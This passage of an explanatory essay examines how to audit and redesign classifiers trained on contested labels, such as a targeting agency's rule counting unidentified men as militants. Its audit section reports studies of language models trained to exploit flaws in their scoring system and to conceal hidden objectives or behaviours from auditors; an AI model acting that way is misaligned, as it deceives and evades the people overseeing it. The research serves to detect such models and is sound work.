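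High agreement can hide rare exceptions too. In the invented file of 1,000 deaths, a surrogate that flags every man would agree 98% of the time with a classifier that flags every man except the 20 whom evidence had cleared. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the two use the same rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that seems to detect the word "lizard" but actually detects "lizard" or a made-up word that no tester would think to try.

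### Asking a language model for its definition

The easiest way to test a language model is to ask it what it counts as a militant. Older models answered such questions very poorly. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on ten types of simple rule, such as whether a text contained a certain word. GPT-3 classified more than 90% of cases correctly but could not state any of the rules in 200 attempts. GPT-4, which learned from examples in its prompt instead, stated 72% of the rules correctly for the three types it handled best.

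Newer models can partly describe what they have learned. Plunkett and colleagues asked a fine-tuned GPT-4o how heavily it weighed each attribute, and its answers correlated at 0.54 with the weights it actually used. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.10, so the fine-tuned model was not just guessing from common sense. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74, including for characters whose weights had not appeared in that training.

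A model can learn to follow a rule before it can report the rule accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and saved versions of it during training. An early version's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. It is therefore best to treat a model's stated definition as a hypothesis, which the evaluator can test on cases where the possible definitions give different labels.

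Some developers put a definition in the prompt instead of training the model on labels, and the model may not follow it. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a detailed guide for classifying news reports of political events into 15 categories. Reversing the order of the entries changed 21.2% of the answers, but overall accuracy was nearly the same (61.9% before and 62.5% after), so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the changes. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had proposed testing whether answers change when the entries are reordered, as one of several checks that need no correct labels.

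He and colleagues also swapped the category names, so that the definition of "protest" appeared under the name "mobilize". Performance fell to 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models may have relied on the words' usual meanings, but parts of the prompt still used the original names, which could also have lowered the score. A similar test could show whether a model applies an agency's unusual definition of "militant" or the everyday one.

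### Changing the institution or the language

An evaluator can give the model the same strike file twice, once on the agency's form and once in a letter from a court, and compare the answers. Different answers would show that the model switches between definitions, but two "militant" answers would not show that it can no longer apply the other definition.

Testing the effect of language takes more care, because translating a file can change its meaning. "Shaheed", for example, has no exact English equivalent. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) avoids this problem by leaving reports of possible human rights violations in their original language and translating only the instructions. Any change in the label must then come from the instructions.

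The results of a language test on one model may not apply to another. *The Shibboleth Effect* (2026) found that switching from English to Turkish could make Llama-4's strategic advice more coercive and Gemini-3.1-Pro's more cooperative. Its design can't separate the effect of the language itself from the effect of the texts written in it. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* provides some evidence that the texts matter. Answers about the war in Ukraine leaned further towards Russia in the languages of countries that gave Ukraine less aid and less support in UN votes.

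### Looking inside the model

When a model gives the agency's answer whatever the prompt, an evaluator can examine its activations. The evaluator trains a probe to predict the rival definition's answers on some cases where the two definitions give different answers, then tests it on others. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, as in the experiments with quirky models, but the model may not use it. The probe might also have learned to combine "armed" and "filmed firing" into a definition that the model never had. The evaluator can get better evidence by changing those activations and checking whether the model's answer changes.

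Internal measurements may also help an evaluator decide whether to trust a model's reports about itself. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of a model mattered for making a choice and which mattered for describing it. In 32 pairs of models, the two patterns were more alike in models that reported accurately (average similarity 0.34) than in those that did not (0.08). The result comes from one narrow task with invented preferences, so a useful test for a targeting model is still some way off.

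### Audits for hidden objectives

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that developers had trained into a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that one team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Those three relied heavily on samples of the training data, which the fourth team couldn't access. Four teams are too few to show how much the data improves an auditor's chances in general.

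In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such tests repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

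| Tools or type of model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus software that has the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Easiest models, average across tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest models, average across tools | 22.2% |

Access to the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, but the best tools used only text. The honesty adjustment made models report faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

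Some failures in audits of this kind may come from the test models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from the benchmark and found that only seven clearly showed their supposed behaviour. It used Qwen3-14B for comparison, so the result probably applies to the smaller Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released and not to the Llama models in the table.

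A counting rule could be easier or harder to find than these behaviours. The models whose behaviour was easiest to find had learned it from documents describing it, and the hardest had learned it from examples. An agency's labels are also examples, so its rule may be hard to find. But the hardest models had also been trained more strongly against confessing, and an agency has no obvious reason to train its classifier that way. The task is also much easier for an auditor who already suspects a rule about military-age males, because checking a guess is easier than coming up with the right one.

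None of these experiments used a model trained on an institution's real labels. *Pando* (2026), the closest in form, trains language models to follow a decision tree that uses some of ten named fields, much as a counting rule might use sex, age and place. It then measures how well an auditor can predict the model's decisions on new cases, with and without tools that examine the model's internals. But the rules are random, so they don't conflict with any definition the model already has. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that tools that find deliberately implanted behaviours may work less well on those that arise naturally.

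### What each level of access permits

| Access | Tests it adds | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Paired cases, separating cases, readable surrogates | Whether the model still holds another definition |
| Model weights | Probes, interventions on activations, retraining on a few cases | Which labels taught the rule |
| Training data | Counts of how labels vary with sex, age and evidence | Why analysts chose those labels |
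| Labelling manual | Test cases written from the official rule | Whether analysts followed the manual |

Access to outputs is most useful if it includes probabilities, which can reveal differences that yes-or-no answers hide, such as the four-point gap between armed and unarmed men in the earlier example. The evaluator must also be able to submit cases. Outsiders who see only which posts a platform has removed, or which houses an army has bombed, can't run a paired-case test.

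An evaluator can find a default in the training data without testing the model. The evaluator selects the files with no evidence about what a man did and calculates the share labeled "militant". A share near 100% would match the rule that Becker and Shane described, and a share near zero would match ODNI's account. The data can also explain a failure that tests have found. Khurana and colleagues looked into why models trained on the sexism and racism dataset missed so much and found that only 64 posts in its training set contained the word "black", and only 11 of those were labeled "racist".

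The manual is often the hardest of these to get for public datasets. Khurana and colleagues could use annotation guidelines for only one of their six datasets and had to rely on short published definitions for the rest. With both the manual and the data, an evaluator can compare the official rule with the one analysts used. If the manual requires evidence of membership and the analysts labelled men as militants without such evidence, they were following a different rule.

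## Training without hiding the definition

Every classifier for a contested category must follow some definition, but its developer can make that definition visible and easier to change. The main remedies apply at different stages, from the form an analyst fills in to how people use the finished model.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Store unknown cases as unknown | The labels | How many of the unknown people were fighters |
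| Label each case under several named definitions | The question the model answers | Which definition to use |
| Predict each annotator's answer separately | How labels are combined | Views that no annotator held |
| Give the model a written policy | Where the definition is kept | Whether the model follows it |
| Name the unwanted rule in training prompts | What the model learns from the same labels | What the model does instead |
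| Document each label | What others can check | Whether anyone acts on it |

### Storing unknown cases as unknown

An analyst who labels an unidentified man a militant records a guess in the same column as other analysts' findings. A better form would have separate fields for the evidence, the label and the reason for the label, and accept "unknown" as a label.

Suppose that evidence such as intercepted calls had confirmed 100 of the 400 fighters in the invented file of 1,000 deaths. Evidence cleared another 20 men, leaving 680 of the 800 men unknown. From these figures, a reader can add the unknown men to the confirmed fighters to get the agency's original count of 780 militants, or use the rule that ODNI described and count only the 100.

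A model trained on these three labels would give every man a 12.5% chance of being labelled militant, 2.5% civilian and 85% unknown. The original model's 97.5% hid how little evidence the agency had. But the new figures don't estimate how many men were fighters. Leaving out the unknown men would make the estimate too high, because 83% of the other 120 were fighters, compared with half of all the men.

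Learning from positive and unlabelled cases can produce an estimate. The developer trains a model to predict which men the agency confirmed as fighters, without assuming that the others were civilians. If the confirmed fighters are a random sample of all the fighters, then

P(fighter | *x*) = P(confirmed | *x*) / *c*,

where *c* is the share of all fighters whom the agency confirmed. Here *c* is 100 out of 400, or 25%, and 12.5% divided by 25% gives the correct answer of 50%.

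The file doesn't contain *c*, and a wrong guess badly distorts the estimated number of fighters. If the developer assumed 12.5%, every man would count as a fighter, but if the developer assumed 50%, only a quarter would. Reviewers could estimate *c* by investigating a random sample of the unknown men. If they found 44 fighters among 100, about 300 of the 680 unknown men would be fighters. Allowing for sampling error, fighters would make up between 42% and 58% of all the men, provided the reviewers could settle every case.

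In the version of the file with a town and a remote valley, the random-sample assumption would fail if the agency confirmed, say, 90 fighters near the town and 10 in the valley.

| Place of death | Men who were fighters | Estimate with one *c* for both places | Estimate with a separate *c* for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the town | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Remote valley | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Using a separate *c* for each place fixes the problem, but reviewers then have to investigate a sample in each one. If the agency had confirmed nobody in the valley, no value of *c* could correct the estimate there.

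Analysts can also misuse the new label. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, an annotator twice marks a false claim that coffee cures depression as "Unverifiable". "Unknown" is also the wrong answer when everyone agrees on the facts but not on the definition, as with the armed group's cook. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a moderation model with a separate "Controversial" label for content that reasonable policies would treat differently. Users can then count that content as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict their policy is.

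### Several labels under named definitions

A developer can go further and store one label for each definition. The cook's record might list him as a militant under the agency's rule and as a civilian under the Red Cross guidance. During training, the model receives each case with the name of a definition and learns to answer according to that definition. A model trained this way on the invented file, given only sex and age, would give each man a 97.5% chance of being a militant under the agency's rule and a 50% chance under the rival definition. A user who saw both figures would know how much the estimate depends on the definition.

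The model can learn the difference only from cases that the two definitions label differently, such as the 380 men whom the agency labelled militants but who count as civilians under the rival definition. Somebody has to relabel enough of those cases, which takes time and evidence. Experiments with "quirky" models suggest that the training is feasible, since those models learned to give different answers for Alice and Bob. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a similar idea by tagging feedback with the kind of evaluation that produced it. Its two small experiments offer initial evidence that such tags can steer a model's behaviour.

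### Predicting individual annotators

When several annotators label the same case, developers usually keep only the majority's answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that this silences minority views. This practice can also make the labels inconsistent, because two posts containing the same phrase may go to different annotators and get opposite labels.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) kept every annotator's answers. Their model processes each post through shared layers, then has a separate output for each annotator. They tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each checked for hate speech by about three of 18 annotators. The majority vote of the model's 18 predicted answers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary model trained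 on majority labels. The new model took only about 9% longer to train.

The new model was better at detecting two of six emotions in Reddit posts, or four of six when the researchers kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The spread of the predicted answers was more clearly useful, because it tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. A platform could use this spread to send divisive posts to human moderators.

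*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets users choose whose predicted answers count. It uses a dataset of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators, who also gave details such as their race, gender and politics. A user describes a 12-person jury, for instance six women and six men, and the software draws 100 juries that fit. It predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

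The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each annotator's groups had an error of 0.81, so much of the gain came from learning how individuals differ from others in their group.

Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool of annotators, and using these juries changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions. The changes were concentrated among comments that divided the annotators.

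Somebody still has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues accept that a user who picks racist jurors will get a racist model, and that a company could blame the jury for its own decisions. They recommend that companies publish the jury's composition and let affected people contest it. They also point out that an ordinary classifier has an implicit jury, which in their data was 74% white.

That is a good reply when annotators disagree, as they do about toxicity. It helps much less with the strike file, because any 12 of the agency's analysts would reach the same verdict. The developer would first need labels from other people, such as lawyers or casualty recorders, and even their votes couldn't establish whether a dead man carried a weapon.

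### Classifiers that read a written policy

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary moderation classifier is never given the policy behind its labels and has to infer it from examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard, released as a research preview in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content as inputs and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. A platform can therefore change its definition by editing the written policy.

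OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both sizes of the model, for the larger general model it came from, and for GPT-5.

| Model | Correct under every policy at once | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat (chatbot queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
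| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The first column is a strict measure because one wrong answer makes the whole case count as wrong. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about 47% if its errors were independent. All three columns compare the model with existing labels, so they have the same limits as any held-out test. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better than the model.

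Because its policy-reading model is expensive to run, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content that model should examine. If a platform trained such a filter on old labels, the policy-reading model could correct the filter's false alarms but would never receive the posts it missed.

A written policy may also leave out much of what trained staff know. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a guide for identifying statements in which politicians claim credit. Coders reached an agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while independent coders who had only the written guide reached about 0.43. More detail does help models. He et al. raised the average F1 score of four models from 0.457 to 0.633 by adding definitions, examples and rules for borderline cases to a bare list of category names.

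Earlier training can still affect how a model applies the policy. *Codebook LLMs* warns that models may label by the concept they learned in pretraining instead of the definition in the prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by deleting from the policy the one rule that a piece of content broke, then checking whether the model's verdict changed to "safe", as it should have. The verdict changed 64% of the time for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and 82% when that model reasoned step by step. It changed only 36% of the time for DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply written policies.

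The test did not include gpt-oss-safeguard, which could do much better. But similar problems occur with images. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that models often recognise risky pictures but don't consistently change their verdicts when the policy changes. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a model fine-tuned on one extreme policy labelled everything safe and scored zero under the other four.

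An evaluator could run the same deletion test on a strike classifier by removing the rule that counts unidentified men as militants by default from its policy. If the model still labels them militants, it is getting that rule from somewhere else. The model's written reasoning can't replace this test, because OpenAI cautions that such reasoning may include language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

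### Inoculation prompting

A developer who has only the agency's labels might try to stop the model from adopting the rule behind them. Inoculation prompting does this by adding an instruction that names the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaving it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour during training.

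The closest test to a contested label comes from a separate paper with the same main title. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, which were selected so that every review that mentioned ambience was positive and all the others were neutral or negative. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the skewed selection. Instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food, worked much worse.

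Each rating in that experiment was correct, and only the selection of reviews was misleading. Nobody appears to have tested the method on labels with a disputed definition. For the strike file, the training prompt might say, "Count every unidentified man of fighting age as a militant." The developer would have to know the rule to write that sentence. When used without the prompt after training, the model might return to its earlier concept of a militant, which it could have learned partly from official statements.

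The model could also apply the rule again after training. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts still brought out the traits they had tried to suppress, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that cues resembling the training data can do the same. The agency's form could easily be such a cue. Even an instruction not to count unidentified men as militants might lead the model to count them, because *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work in which statements similar to the training prompt triggered the unwanted behaviour despite meaning the opposite. The same paper notes that Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models, but that it only partly prevents models from exploiting flaws in their scoring during reinforcement learning.

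### What a label record should contain

All these remedies are easier if each label comes with a record of how the institution chose it. The record for an unidentified man in the strike file might look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition and version | Agency counting rule, version 3 |
| Evidence and source | Drone video; no name or intercepted calls |
| Reason for the label | Man of fighting age near a target |
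| Whether a default decided it | Yes |
| Label under other definitions | Civilian, if doubt counts in his favour |
| Appeals and corrections | Family disputes the label; no decision yet |
| Intended use | Defence of a base |

An agency that can't publish its sources could still publish totals. In the invented file, readers would learn that the default decided 680 of the 780 militant labels, or 87%. Records also make corrections much easier. A company that recorded which policy version produced each removal could find every label that depended on an abandoned rule, or on the designation of someone who has since been taken off the list.

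Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) want to document bias with statistics. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, they deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets. Removing members of a disadvantaged group did less harm than expected, while wrongly changing their labels could do far more, especially when other features revealed who belonged to the group. They propose a "Data Bias Profile" that measures such problems without outside information. Developers can use it to spot risky data, but it can't establish whether the original labels were right. In their experiments, the researchers treated those labels as unbiased, including the arrest-based ones in the COMPAS data.

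### Data duties in the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require some of this documentation for high-risk systems. Developers will need procedures covering where their data came from, how people labelled it and what the developers assume it measures. They will also have to look for gaps in the data and for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data will have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

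Article 10's duty to state what the data is supposed to measure comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a counting rule. But the article doesn't require them to compare that rule with a rival definition. Nobody can tell whether a label is free of errors until someone has chosen a definition. Ceccon and colleagues add that the rules leave open how a developer can show it has done enough to find and reduce bias.

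These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The high-risk list includes some uses in law enforcement and the courts, so a European version of the court risk scores would probably be covered. Ordinary content moderation is not on the list. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a targeting system like Lavender would be exempt even if a European army built it.

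### When to build no classifier

Better labels can't help if the model's inputs contain no evidence about the target concept. If the inputs are only sex and age, a model trained on perfect labels would still give every man in the invented file a 50% chance of being a fighter, so no cut-off could separate the fighters from the shopkeepers. In that case, the developer should collect different information or abandon the project.

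A classifier is also unnecessary when the institution wants to apply a short rule. If an agency intends to count every unidentified man as a militant, a line of ordinary code can do that exactly, including the exception for men whom evidence has cleared. Anyone allowed to see the code can read the definition and challenge it. A model trained on the results would apply the same rule less exactly and make it harder to find.

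The case against building a model is strongest when mistakes are irreversible and nobody can get enough outside evidence to measure them. A platform can restore a video it wrongly removed, and the person who posted it can appeal, but an attack on someone a model wrongly selected can't be undone or appealed. If officers would use the same default to choose targets without a model, that is a reason to change the default for people too. Choosing without a model would also be slower, which at least leaves more time to find out who someone is.
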